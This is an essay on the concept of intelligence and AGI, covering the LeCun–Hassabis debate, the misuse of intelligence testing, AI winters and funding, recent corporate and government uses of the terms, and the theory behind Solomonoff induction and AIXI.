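Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, objects to the word "general" but keeps the word "intelligence", which to him is mostly the ability to predict the consequences of actions and to plan with those predictions. In The Information Bottleneck's podcast episode *EP20* (2025), he said that there is no such thing as general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes him as saying that the term is supposed to mean human-level intelligence, but humans are highly specialised and only seem general to themselves. He had made a similar point in a talk reported by Columbia Engineering, saying that the only problems we can imagine are the ones we can imagine.

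Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, a practical consequence of the no-free-lunch theorems (roughly, that no learning method is best for every problem). But he argued that brains are general in the same way as Turing machines, which are idealised computers, because they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

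LeCun and Hassabis also drew opposite lessons from chess. LeCun said people are terrible at it because they lack the memory and speed to search through the possible moves. Hassabis found it amazing that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess.

Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors gave a fuller answer in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that humans are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense. They doubt that the brain is even approximately a Turing machine. Even if it is, they say, its limited memory, time and attention restrict it to a tiny fraction of possible problems.

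Simple counting supports this view. Ten yes-or-no inputs can occur in 1,024 combinations, so there are 2^1,024 ways to sort those combinations into two classes, a number with more than 300 digits. A brain could learn only a tiny fraction of these.

But the same is true of every computer anyone could build. By this standard nothing is general, and the word no longer distinguishes Kasparov, who could adapt to new rules, from Deep Blue, which couldn't. Almost all of those ways of sorting are also patternless lists, and few people would worry about being unable to memorise them.

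Chess doesn't prove that humans are specialised either. Goldfeder and colleagues ask whether Magnus Carlsen is "actually any good at chess" and answer that he isn't, compared with the best programs. This is a good reason not to treat human performance as a ceiling. But people can learn chess, law and plumbing, though evolution prepared them for none of these. Learning all three and still losing to a machine at chess is roughly what one would expect of a generalist.

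Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines has the opposite weakness, because it counts too many systems as general. With unlimited time and memory, a 1980s home computer could run any program too, including one that learns. People differ from it in how much they learn with the time and memory they have.

The two sides disagree less on that point than the tone of their exchange suggests. Hassabis accepts that real systems specialise. Goldfeder and colleagues describe human adaptability as incredible within the range of tasks we evolved for, and they want the field to aim for systems that can quickly learn a wide range of new tasks. Speed and range both come in degrees, so a definition of intelligence could include them without deciding whether humans count as general.

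### A word used to rank people

The other argument for dropping the concept is that people have misused it. In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the biologist Stephen Jay Gould accused intelligence testers of turning a statistical abstraction into a thing inside the head and ranking people by how much of it they had. Alfred Binet had developed his test in France to identify schoolchildren who needed extra help, and Gould approved of that purpose. He blamed American psychologists for treating the scores as a measure of fixed, inherited worth. Some of them used test results to argue for restricting immigration from southern and eastern Europe, and for sterilising people they classed as feeble-minded.

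In *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020), the philosopher Stephen Cave argued that claims of superior intelligence had long served to justify the rule of men over women and of Europeans over the people they colonised. In his view this legacy still affects debates about AI. For example, people who associate intelligence with dominance will readily expect a superintelligent machine to dominate them.

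This history helps to explain why, as Legg observed, many people thought it wise to avoid the subject, but it does not show that the concept is faulty. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) addresses the concept itself, calling intelligence a thick concept, the philosophers' term for one that both describes and evaluates. To call behaviour intelligent is partly to approve of it, so anyone who defines intelligence has to decide which behaviour is desirable.

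Blili-Hamelin and colleagues apply this to definitions of AGI. OpenAI's emphasis on economically valuable work implies that other work matters less. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar propose a test in which a machine has to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested one in which it has to enter an average American home and make coffee. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, presents itself as a neutral vocabulary for comparing systems. But it leaves out physical tasks without explaining why, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interpret as a preference for mental over physical work.

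*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, which shares several authors with that paper, makes the same complaint about Legg and Hutter, listing universal intelligence among the proposals that present a choice of values as a technical matter. It also criticises the pursuit of top benchmark scores. Benchmarks poorly reflect how models perform in real use, but the pursuit persists because it brings reputation and money.

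These are good reasons to be open about the choices behind a definition, but weaker reasons to do without one. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't regard values in a definition as a flaw, and they give health as another example of a thick concept. Doctors may disagree about what health includes, but they can still tell that someone with pneumonia is ill, and they can still measure blood pressure.

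Many psychologists also rejected Gould's view of their field. In December 1994, during the row over *The Bell Curve*, a book that linked IQ to class and race, *The Wall Street Journal* printed a statement by Linda Gottfredson, signed by 52 experts. It described intelligence as a very general mental capability that tests measure well, and it denied that the tests were biased against Black Americans. But Gottfredson had invited 131 researchers to sign, and 48 of the 100 who answered in time declined. The statement's definition lists reasoning, planning, solving problems, abstract thought, understanding complex ideas and learning, which someone who shares Minsky's view could read as a list of the separate abilities that the word "intelligence" covers.

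A concept can be meaningful even if people have used it to do harm. Eugenicists relied on heredity at least as much as on intelligence, and children do inherit traits from their parents. Still, given this history, people have reason to ask what a new measure of intelligence will be used for. Legg and Hutter wanted theirs for machines, but they meant it to apply to any agent, including people.

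## The explanation from failed promises and lost funding

Besides the quarrels in psychology, AI researchers had a social reason from their own field's history to avoid the subject of intelligence. In the 1960s, leading researchers promised machines as capable as people. They failed to build them, and funders cut back. According to this explanation, researchers learned that they lost credibility when they talked about real intelligence, so they stopped talking about it and never analysed it.

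Legg tells the story in the last chapter of his thesis, starting with Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work a man can do". After a decade of well-publicised failures, funding agencies began to ask where the intelligent machines were. Their cuts started the first "AI winter", a period when funding and interest fall. Expert systems brought a brief recovery in the early 1980s, but by the end of the decade they had disappointed people too. Researchers in some areas then distanced themselves from the label "artificial intelligence" and stressed that their work was practical and limited. The mood had been improving for years when Legg submitted his thesis in 2008, yet he still described the topic as "almost taboo".

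The topic he meant was superintelligent machines, not the definition of intelligence. His history therefore explains why researchers avoided grand forecasts, but we have to infer that they avoided defining intelligence for the same reason. The inference is plausible. Critics can judge a scheduling program by its schedules, but a researcher who claims to be building intelligence and defines it exactly gives them a standard on which the program will score close to zero.

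However, a definition could have protected researchers by showing the public how far a program that played draughts was from doing any work a man can do. Fear of ridicule could therefore have led a cautious researcher either to define intelligence or to avoid defining it. Legg's account is also short and partly second-hand (he takes Simon's forecast from Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of AI), so it helps to compare it with what people wrote at the time.

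### The forecasts and the first cuts

Like Simon, other leaders of the field made optimistic predictions. In 1958 Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 29 years longer than that. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

Machine translation lost its funding first. In 1966 ALPAC, a committee advising the US government, reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and American agencies largely stopped paying for it.

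The best-known attack came from Britain, where the Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician known for his work on fluids, to review AI as an outsider. In his 1973 report, he wrote that no part of the field had produced "the major impact that was then promised". He also mentioned letters from respected scientists who, in 1972, still thought all-purpose machine intelligence on a human scale was possible in the 1980s.

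Lighthill's main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. If a program has ten options at each step, there are 100,000 possible five-step plans and 10^20 possible twenty-step plans. A method that works on a table with a few toy blocks may therefore be useless in an ordinary room, even on a much faster computer.

Lighthill sorted AI into three kinds of work: advanced automation, or building machines for practical jobs; the use of computers to study the brain; and work meant to connect the two, mostly the building of general-purpose robots. He thought the first two deserved support although they had fallen short of expectations, and that the third had failed. British funding for AI afterwards shrank to a handful of universities.

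This scheme matters more to the concept of intelligence than the size of the cuts does. Researchers could justify their work by its uses or by what it revealed about brains, but the scheme had no category for the study of intelligence in general. John McCarthy objected to this in his reply to the report, saying that the field's main scientific business was to study information and problem solving independently of any application and of how people or animals do it. Defining intelligence for any agent would have been work of this kind, and a funder who accepted Lighthill's scheme would have had no reason to pay for it. The scheme therefore supports the explanation from funding better than Simon's forecast does, because it shows how a cut could discourage theory as well as boasting.

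Lighthill's influence was mainly in Britain, though. In the United States, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment in 1969, which barred the Defense Department from paying for research without a direct military purpose. The amendment affected many sciences. American AI depended heavily on defence money, so it would have come under pressure even if its researchers had promised nothing.

### Programs named after mental powers

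In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott attacked his colleagues' habits in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. He opened by saying that the field had always been "on the border of respectability", and he named Lighthill among the critics who thought it had crossed that border.

McDermott's chief complaint was about what he called wishful mnemonics. Programmers who name part of a program UNDERSTAND may come to believe that it understands, and so may their readers, although the computer would run it the same way under any other name. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it did some of the work of understanding. He also thought the name of the General Problem Solver, a famous early program by Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw, had caused needless excitement, and that "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" would have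 been more accurate.

McDermott cared about the field's reputation, and his essay shows that at least one insider thought inflated language was damaging it. But his reasons for objecting to it were mostly intellectual. The grand names hid how little the programs did, including from the people who wrote them, and that would have been a problem even with unlimited funding.

Following McDermott's advice also requires examining mental concepts, because a researcher needs some account of what understanding involves to decide whether G0034 deserves the name UNDERSTAND. It is much easier to drop the impressive word and skip the analysis. Some researchers may have ended up with modest vocabulary and no theory of intelligence this way, although we can't tell from his essay how many did.

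### Expert systems and the second winter

The recovery of the early 1980s came from expert systems, which stored a specialist's knowledge as a large set of rules and were not presented as generally intelligent. The success usually cited is a program that chose the components for each order of a new computer from the Digital Equipment Corporation. By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year, according to Russell and Norvig.

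Many other expert systems were less profitable. People had to write the rules by hand and keep them consistent as the business changed, and the programs failed badly on cases the rules did not cover. In the late 1980s the market for the specialised computers that ran many of these systems collapsed, and a second AI winter began.

McDermott had anticipated this on a panel at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, where he described a worst case in which the big government projects failed, the new companies went under and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. Everybody would then hurry to rename their research projects. He said some people called this condition the "AI winter". His remark is useful evidence because he made it during the boom, before there was a failure to explain, and because he assumed that researchers would change their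 vocabulary to protect their funding.

In October 2005, John Markoff of *The New York Times* reported that at AI's low point some computer scientists and software engineers had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" "for fear of being viewed as wild-eyed dreamers". This agrees with Legg's account, though "some" could mean a few people or most of the field.

These researchers avoided the name of a field with a bad reputation, but some kept the contentious word "intelligence". For example, "computational intelligence" was an alternative name for neural networks, evolutionary algorithms and related methods. Not every alternative name was coined to hide a link to AI, either. Arthur Samuel was already writing about "machine learning" in 1959, when AI was in fashion, and people who used the term in 1990 may simply have been describing their work. There is good evidence that researchers avoided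 the label, but it is weaker evidence that they avoided the concept for the same reason.

### A new name for the old goal

If "artificial intelligence" now meant modest, practical programs, people who still wanted to build a machine with human-level abilities needed another name. The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. Gubrud, who was worried about a new arms race, used it for systems that would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and replace human intelligence in essentially any industrial or military operation. He worked outside AI and had no career in the field to protect, and hardly anyone in AI noticed the phrase.

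Legg came up with the term again a few years later, when Ben Goertzel, who had employed him at Webmind, was putting together a book about attempts to build machines with broad intelligence. Goertzel had considered the title "Real AI", which would have implied that other researchers were not working on real AI. Legg proposed "Artificial General Intelligence", and the book appeared under that title in 2007. A small community formed around the name through a workshop in 2006 and annual conferences from 2008.

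Legg's thesis, from the same year as the first of those conferences, reports that books predicting advanced AI had started to appear and that major conferences had held workshops on "human-level AI". But he described these ideas as fringe and wrote that most researchers were very sceptical about seeing truly intelligent machines in their lifetimes. AIXI, the ideal agent of Hutter's theory, was little known in universities. It had excited people in the AGI community, but Legg thought that even they were confused about it.

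Money still mattered. In his acknowledgements, Legg thanked the Swiss National Science Foundation and added that many funding agencies would not support "such blue-sky research". He had reason to feel neglected, so he was not a neutral judge of funders. But the foundation did fund him, so a theory of intelligence could get funding in the 2000s.

The separate label probably gave a few people somewhere to discuss intelligence without having to apologize for it, but it also let everyone else treat the subject as that group's business and ignore it.

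### How well the dates fit

If researchers avoided defining intelligence because they lost funding, they should have analysed the concept freely before the cuts, stopped afterwards, and started again when the money came back. The prediction about the period before the cuts does not match the history at all.

Turing declined to define thinking in 1950, before the field had a name or any funding to lose. The name comes from a 1955 proposal in which McCarthy, Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They described the problem of artificial intelligence as making a machine behave in ways people would call intelligent if a human behaved like that. This leaves what counts as intelligent to ordinary judgement. By 1961 Minsky was arguing, as he later did in *The Society of Mind*, that the word "intelligence"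 mostly covers what we do not yet understand.

All of them avoided defining intelligence while the field's prospects looked excellent, and Turing and Minsky gave reasons unrelated to funding. The funding cuts therefore can't have started the habit, though they may have made it harder to break.

The explanation fits the middle period only a little better. Most of the AI researchers' definitions that Legg and Hutter collected came after the first winter. James Albus published his in 1991, in the middle of the second, when fear for their reputations should have most discouraged researchers from defining intelligence. Albus worked at a US government laboratory, so he may have had less to fear than someone who depended on grants. The collection is too haphazard to prove much, but it gives no sign that the winters made definitions rarer.

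The return of the word fits the explanation well. In 2010 Legg co-founded DeepMind to build general intelligence, and Google bought the company in 2014. OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, put AGI at the centre of its charter in 2018. As investment grew, executives began to speak publicly about AGI with a confidence that would have embarrassed most researchers in 1995.

Money may not have been the cause even here. In Legg's account, better algorithms and hardware restored the field's reputation, which improved funding. That progress could have revived both the talk and the funding. The AGI community also adopted its name and held its first meetings before the large investments arrived, so those investments did not prompt the first people to use the word again.

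Lost funding explains researchers' caution about labels and forecasts fairly well, but it explains much less of their neglect of the concept of intelligence. Most papers still did not define intelligence when Højer and colleagues wrote in 2025, although AI companies were by then attracting enormous sums. If researchers had avoided defining it only to protect their funding, they should have stopped avoiding it by then. The habit may have outlasted the funding problems, but it may also have persisted because there were good intellectual reasons for it.

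### A contract that depended on AGI

For some years, the definition of AGI directly affected companies' commercial rights. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) describes a clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest backer, under which Microsoft could lose some of its rights to OpenAI's models and products if OpenAI declared that it had achieved AGI. The clause gave the two companies opposing interests in how strictly AGI was defined, since a looser definition would have favored OpenAI.

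A clause like this needs a criterion that both sides can check. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the companies had agreed on one in 2023. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had developed systems capable of generating at least $100 billion in profits. Accountants can check that, but it has little to do with intelligence, because a narrow program that was very good at placing advertisements might qualify and a highly intelligent one that OpenAI gave away would not.

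The companies changed the arrangement in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured itself as a for-profit business. Microsoft secured rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032, and an independent panel of experts would have to confirm any declaration of AGI. WAM's *Microsoft, OpenAI rewrite partnership* (2026) reports that under this deal Microsoft's exclusive access was to last until OpenAI reached AGI, so the timing of AGI still mattered. The panel removed the obvious conflict of interest, but its members would still have needed to decide what counted as AGI.

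The panel never had to do so, because on 27 April 2026 the companies announced a new agreement without the clause. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence through 2032, however far the technology advances. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a fixed total, and Exame notes that these payments no longer depend on AGI. OpenAI also has no formal duty to announce it if it reaches AGI.

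In about three years, the companies replaced a profit target with a panel, and then the panel with fixed dates. Exame describes the change partly as a way for Microsoft to stop depending on an abstract definition that is hard to prove. That seems right, but The Decoder also cites a report that the immediate trigger was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon, which Microsoft feared would breach their contract. The episode shows that a company can invoke AGI as its goal for years without a definition that a business partner would rely on.

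### Super intelligence by executive order

The word that Legg found almost taboo in 2008 became official US government vocabulary in 2026. On 29 September, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that requires federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" wherever the law allows. Hindustan Times printed the order in full in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that it includes the vice president and the treasury secretary.

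Croxton (2026) points out in *'Super Intelligence'* that the phrase was already a technical term. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used "superintelligence" for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. Trump's order sets no such threshold and, for now, defines super intelligence as whatever existing law calls artificial intelligence. That law, *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, covers machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. On a natural reading, this includes a program that recommends films, so such a program now counts as super intelligence in federal correspondence.

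The order's opening justifies the new name by the abilities of today's most advanced systems, but its definition also covers the simplest ones. In IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Trump said he chose the name because "super is the best word of all" and also the simplest. Hindustan Times describes the aim as improving the public's increasingly negative view of AI, and mentions a poll in which 73% of respondents would oppose a new data centre in their community. Trump dropped the name "artificial intelligence" because it had become unpopular and did not sound ambitious enough, whereas researchers in the second winter had dropped it because it sounded too ambitious.

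On the same day, he and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety agreement. The passages IANS quotes from it do not define "super intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes a one-page document that asks companies for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. These measures apply to companies that develop and deploy frontier models, the most advanced ones, and address specific dangers such as hacking and chemical weapons. A company could carry out all of these measures without deciding what super intelligence is.

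So the word has returned to contracts and government documents with very little definition. Some researchers now propose explicit criteria for AGI, but Microsoft and OpenAI no longer need such criteria, and the White House has so far not used any.

A legal definition may still follow. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose one that reflects the abilities of current systems, a deadline that Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) puts in late November. The law firm adds that the proposal might never become public and that only Congress can change the statute. Without waiting for the proposal, Trump said after the November midterm elections that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, would soon make the term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026)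 quotes his reason: the chairman "likes ACCURACY in language".

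## The philosophy behind universal AI

Universal AI gives an exact account of what an ideally intelligent agent would do, which the contracts and executive orders lacked. Marcus Hutter started from an old problem in philosophy, how anyone can learn from experience, rather than from an analysis of the word "intelligence", and he combined several people's partial answers. In *Unifying Foundations of Intelligent Agents*, Hutter (2016) writes the combination as a sum in which Ockham, Epicurus, Bayes and Turing give Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, and Solomonoff plus Richard Bellman's theory of planning gives universal AI.

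### From Hume's problem to Bayes's rule

People who have always found flames hot expect the next flame to be hot. In the 18th century the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what justifies this. Logic doesn't, because a cold flame would involve no contradiction. Pointing out that such expectations have usually come true doesn't answer him, because it predicts future success from past success, which is the kind of inference he was questioning. Hume did not advise people to give up these expectations, and he thought custom would make them expect heat whether or not they could defend doing so.

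In the second century, the sceptic Sextus Empiricus pointed out that someone who has examined only some cases may find an exception among the rest. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, accept his argument but don't think it damages induction. It shows that nobody should be completely certain of a generalisation, but we can still be 99% confident of one. The remaining problem is to work out how confident the evidence should make us.

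The Greek philosopher Epicurus (about 341–270 BC) held that we should keep every hypothesis that fits the observations. Legg illustrates this with a parent who comes home to find a chair against the refrigerator and cookies missing from the jar on top. The daughter is the obvious suspect, but an unusually short burglar would also explain the scene. A parent who had ruled out the burglar would have to reconsider after noticing that the television was also gone.

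Epicurus's rule alone would make a watch useless, because a watch that shows one o'clock may be right or may be two hours slow. People tend to choose the simpler explanation, a preference known as Occam's razor, after the 14th-century friar William of Ockham. Legg's example is the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7. Most people expect 9 next, although the formula 2*n* − 1 + (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4) also fits these four numbers and gives 33.

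Some versions of Occam's razor contradict Epicurus because they require discarding every hypothesis except the simplest. Universal AI keeps all the hypotheses and gives the simpler ones more weight.

Thomas Bayes, an 18th-century English minister, found the rule for changing such weights as evidence comes in. Each hypothesis *h* starts with a prior probability P(*h*). After the data *D*, its probability becomes

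P(*h* | *D*) = P(*D* | *h*) × P(*h*) / P(*D*)

P(*D* | *h*) is the probability of the data if *h* is true. P(*D*) is the sum of P(*D* | *h*) × P(*h*) over all the hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities, called posteriors, add up to 1. Legg applies the rule to a coin that has landed heads four times in a row. The coin may be fair, double-headed or double-tailed, and each possibility has a prior of 1/3. The probability of four heads is 1/16 for a fair coin, 1 for a double-headed coin and 0 for a double-tailed one, so the posteriors are 1/17, 16/17 and 0.

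Bayes's rule does not determine the priors. Equal priors seem fair, but they depend on how one lists the possibilities. If a coin may be biased towards heads, biased towards tails or fair, equal priors give it one chance in three of being fair. If the possibilities are listed only as "biased" and "fair", it has one chance in two. With infinitely many hypotheses, equal priors are impossible, because giving each hypothesis the same probability above zero would make the total exceed 1.

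Suppose we spread the prior evenly over a continuous range, treating every proportion of black ravens between 0 and 100% as equally likely. Each exact proportion, including 100%, then has a prior probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that after seeing a million black ravens and no others, we would still be certain that not all ravens are black.

### Hypotheses as programs

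To base the priors on simplicity, we need a measure of simplicity that applies to every hypothesis. Alan Turing made one possible in 1936, when he described the universal Turing machine. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to fixed rules, and a universal one can imitate any other from a description of it, much as a laptop can run any program. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a universal Turing machine can compute anything that a person could work out by following a fixed procedure. If a hypothesis makes definite predictions, or gives definite probabilities, we can therefore write it as a program.

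The length of the program then measures how complex the hypothesis is. Legg gives a one-line program that prints 1 forever, and estimates that a program for the digits of π would be at least ten times as long. The Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov turned this idea into a definition. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x* is the length in bits of the shortest program *p* that makes a universal machine U print it:

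K(*x*) = min { length(*p*) : U(*p*) = *x* }

A thousand 9s in a row have low complexity because a short loop can print them. A typical random number of a thousand digits has no pattern, so a program that prints it has to contain more or less the whole number.

These lengths depend on the reference machine U, which is in effect the programming language. But any universal machine can run another's programs with a translator, so switching machines changes K by at most the length of a translator for any string. Critics doubt that this is enough to make the measure objective.

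A more immediate problem is that no program can compute K in general. To know that a program is the shortest one that prints a string, we have to rule out every shorter program, and some of those keep running. We have no general way to tell whether one of these will eventually print the string or run forever. Compressing a file gives an upper limit on its complexity, but a better compressor might still lower that limit.

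### Solomonoff's prior

Solomonoff (1926–2009), an American pioneer of AI, combined these ideas in a paper of 1964. Imagine producing a program by flipping a coin for each bit and running it on a universal machine. Most such programs print nothing of interest, but a few print recognisable patterns. Solomonoff's prior M(*x*) is the probability that the output begins with the string *x*. Coin flips produce a particular program of *n* bits with probability 2^(−*n*), so

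M(*x*) = Σ 2^(−length(*p*)), summed over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*

The sum leaves out any program that is just a shorter one with unused bits added to the end. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so short programs contribute most.

Rathmanner and Hutter also derive this preference for short programs from equal probabilities, without assuming that simpler programs are more likely. Suppose an unknown program of at most *L* bits governs the world, and give every string of *L* bits the same probability, 2^(−*L*). If a program needs only *n* bits, the remaining *L* − *n* bits can be filled in 2^(*L* − *n*) ways. All the resulting strings do the same thing, so together they have probability 2^(*L* − *n*) × 2^(−*L*) = 2^(−*n*), which is higher for shorter programs.

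Rathmanner and Hutter call this a fundamental justification for Occam's razor. The result is elegant, but it treats strings of bits equally, and the machine determines what each string does. Someone who doubts that the world is likely to be simple may also doubt that a random string of bits is a good model of how the world came about.

The prior solves the earlier problems with equal shares. Every computable hypothesis gets a weight above zero, as Epicurus would want, and the infinitely many weights add up to no more than 1. The hypothesis that all ravens are black starts with a positive probability because 100% is a simple number. Its probability approaches 1 as more ravens appear, provided all of them are black. Rathmanner and Hutter admit that nobody had rigorously shown that each raven raises the probability by the right amount.

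### A worked prediction

Suppose a sequence begins 1111 and there are only three hypotheses about what produces it. The program lengths here are invented, and real ones would depend on the machine.

| Hypothesis | Length | Prior weight | Probability of 1111 | Weight × probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ones | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1 | 32/256 | 32/34 |
| Fair coin | 4 bits | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/256 | 1/34 |
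| Four ones, then zeros | 8 bits | 1/256 | 1 | 1/256 | 1/34 |

The products add up to 34/256, and dividing each by that total gives the posteriors. "All ones" makes the next symbol certain to be 1, the fair coin gives 1 a probability of one half, and "four ones, then zeros" rules it out. The probability that the next symbol is 1 is therefore

32/34 × 1 + 1/34 × 1/2 + 1/34 × 0 = 32.5/34 ≈ 0.956

The fair coin and "four ones, then zeros" end up equally probable. The coin is a much simpler hypothesis, but it makes four ones in a row unlikely. "Four ones, then zeros" fits the data perfectly, but its program is longer because it has to specify when to switch.

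M adds up programs with fixed outputs, so it includes a fair coin as a 4-bit instruction to copy whatever bits come next. Followed by 1111, this instruction makes an 8-bit program with weight 1/256, the same number as in the table.

If the next symbol is 1, the probability of "all ones" rises to 64/65. If it is 0, "all ones" is ruled out, and the probability of "four ones, then zeros" rises to 2/3 and that of the fair coin to 1/3. Someone who had kept only the simplest hypothesis would then have none left, which is a good reason to follow Epicurus and keep every hypothesis consistent with the data.

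### The limit on total error

In 1978 Solomonoff proved that a predictor using his prior makes only a limited amount of error, even over an infinite sequence. Let μ be the unknown computable process that generates the sequence. At each step, take the difference between the probability that M gives to a symbol and its true probability under μ, and square it. In the version that Rathmanner and Hutter give,

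expected total of the squared errors < K(μ) × ln 2 + a constant

where ln 2 is about 0.69. Legg's version, for a closely related prior, has half this figure because he counts the error on only one of the two possible symbols. An infinite series of positive errors can have a finite total only if the errors shrink towards zero, so the predictions approach the true probabilities. Convergence takes longer when μ is complex.

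The proof is short for a sequence with no randomness. A program of K bits prints the sequence, so M assigns every opening stretch of it a probability of at least 2^(−K). This probability is the product of the probabilities *q* that M assigned to each correct symbol in turn, so the sum of −ln *q* over those symbols is at most K × ln 2. The probability assigned to the wrong symbol at each step is 1 − *q*, which is never more than −ln *q*, so the total probability assigned to wrong symbols is also at most K × ln 2.

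In the worked example, "all ones" is 3 bits long, so the limit is 3 × 0.69, or about 2.1. If the three hypotheses are the only candidates and the ones continue forever, the actual total is about 0.4. The errors don't shrink at every step. The predicted chance of a 0 falls to about 3% for the fourth symbol, rises to 4% for the fifth because "four ones, then zeros" predicts a 0 there, and then drops below 1%.

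Solomonoff's full prior does the same on a larger scale. It gives a break in the pattern a higher probability after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, because a program can specify a round number in fewer bits. Rathmanner and Hutter defend this as reasonable caution, since simple numbers often matter in nature and technology. They add that the probability is tiny in both cases.

They also use a related theorem to answer Hume, who said that induction presupposes that the future will resemble the past. The theorem's limit on future errors depends on how many extra bits it takes to describe the process given the data so far. Few bits are needed if the future resembles the past, but if it will be very different, the limit is almost as high as it was at the start. For example, if a sequence repeats one image that takes a million bits to describe, the predictor may make many errors on the first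 copy but very few afterwards.

### Whether this solves induction

Legg writes that the problem of induction "might be considered solved" if Solomonoff's model were computable. Rathmanner and Hutter go further and say that Solomonoff solved inductive reasoning in much the same sense that classical logic solved deductive reasoning.

This is a strong claim if the problem is to find a good general rule for learning from evidence. It is weaker as an answer to Hume, who wanted a justification for such learning. The theorem guarantees success only if a computable process generates the data. The best evidence for that condition is that computable theories have worked well in physics so far, which is itself an inductive argument. Solomonoff still needed an assumption, though his is weaker and more precise than the assumption that nature is uniform.

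Nobody can compute M, which is also a large concession. Rathmanner and Hutter compare M to perfect chess, which a program could play by searching every possible game. No computer can do that in practice, but the idea still guides real chess programs. The comparison is a little generous, because a large enough computer could finish the chess search, but no computer could calculate M exactly. Rathmanner and Hutter also acknowledge that other methods may do better on short sequences, where the constants in the theorems can matter more than the guarantee.

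### AIXI's choice rule

Someone who has predicted the weather still has to decide what to take on a walk. Hutter's course slides, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, assign the umbrella a loss of 0.1 in sunshine and 0.3 in rain, and sunglasses a loss of 0 in sunshine and 1 in rain. Solomonoff's prior can supply the probability of rain, *p*. The expected loss is 0.1 + 0.2*p* for the umbrella and *p* for the sunglasses, so the umbrella is better when *p* is above 1/8.

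Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather, but a chess move affects everything that happens afterwards, so a chess player has to plan. Bellman's equations, from the 1950s, show how to plan for the highest expected reward if the agent knows how its environment responds. Hutter replaced the known environment with a weighted mixture of all computable environments, just as Solomonoff had done for prediction. The resulting agent is AIXI. At step *t* it chooses the action

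*a*ₜ = argmax(*a*ₜ) Σ(*x*ₜ) max(*a*ₜ₊₁) Σ(*x*ₜ₊₁) … max(*a*ₘ) Σ(*x*ₘ) (γₜ*r*ₜ + … + γₘ*r*ₘ) × ξ(*x*ₜ…*x*ₘ | history, *a*ₜ…*a*ₘ)

The symbol in brackets after each argmax, max or Σ is the one that varies. Each *a* is an action, and each *x* is the observation and reward *r* that the environment sends back.

The rule is easiest to understand from right to left. ξ is the mixture, in which each environment ν, written as a program, has the weight 2^(−K(ν)). ξ gives the probability of each possible series of responses, given the history so far and a series of planned actions. Environments in which the actual history was impossible no longer count.

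The sum γₜ*r*ₜ + … + γₘ*r*ₘ is the reward the agent would collect from now on. The factors γ weight each reward by when it arrives, and someone has to choose them. Legg compares an agent that earns 0.5 at every step with one that explores for 90 steps at 0.1 each and then earns 1 at every step. The steady agent leads by 50 to 19 after 100 steps, but the explorer leads by 919 to 500 after 1,000.

Each Σ averages over the possible responses, and each max represents the agent taking the best action available once it has seen the response. The argmax at the front gives the action that begins the best plan. The last step considered is *m*, which grows without limit in the full rule.

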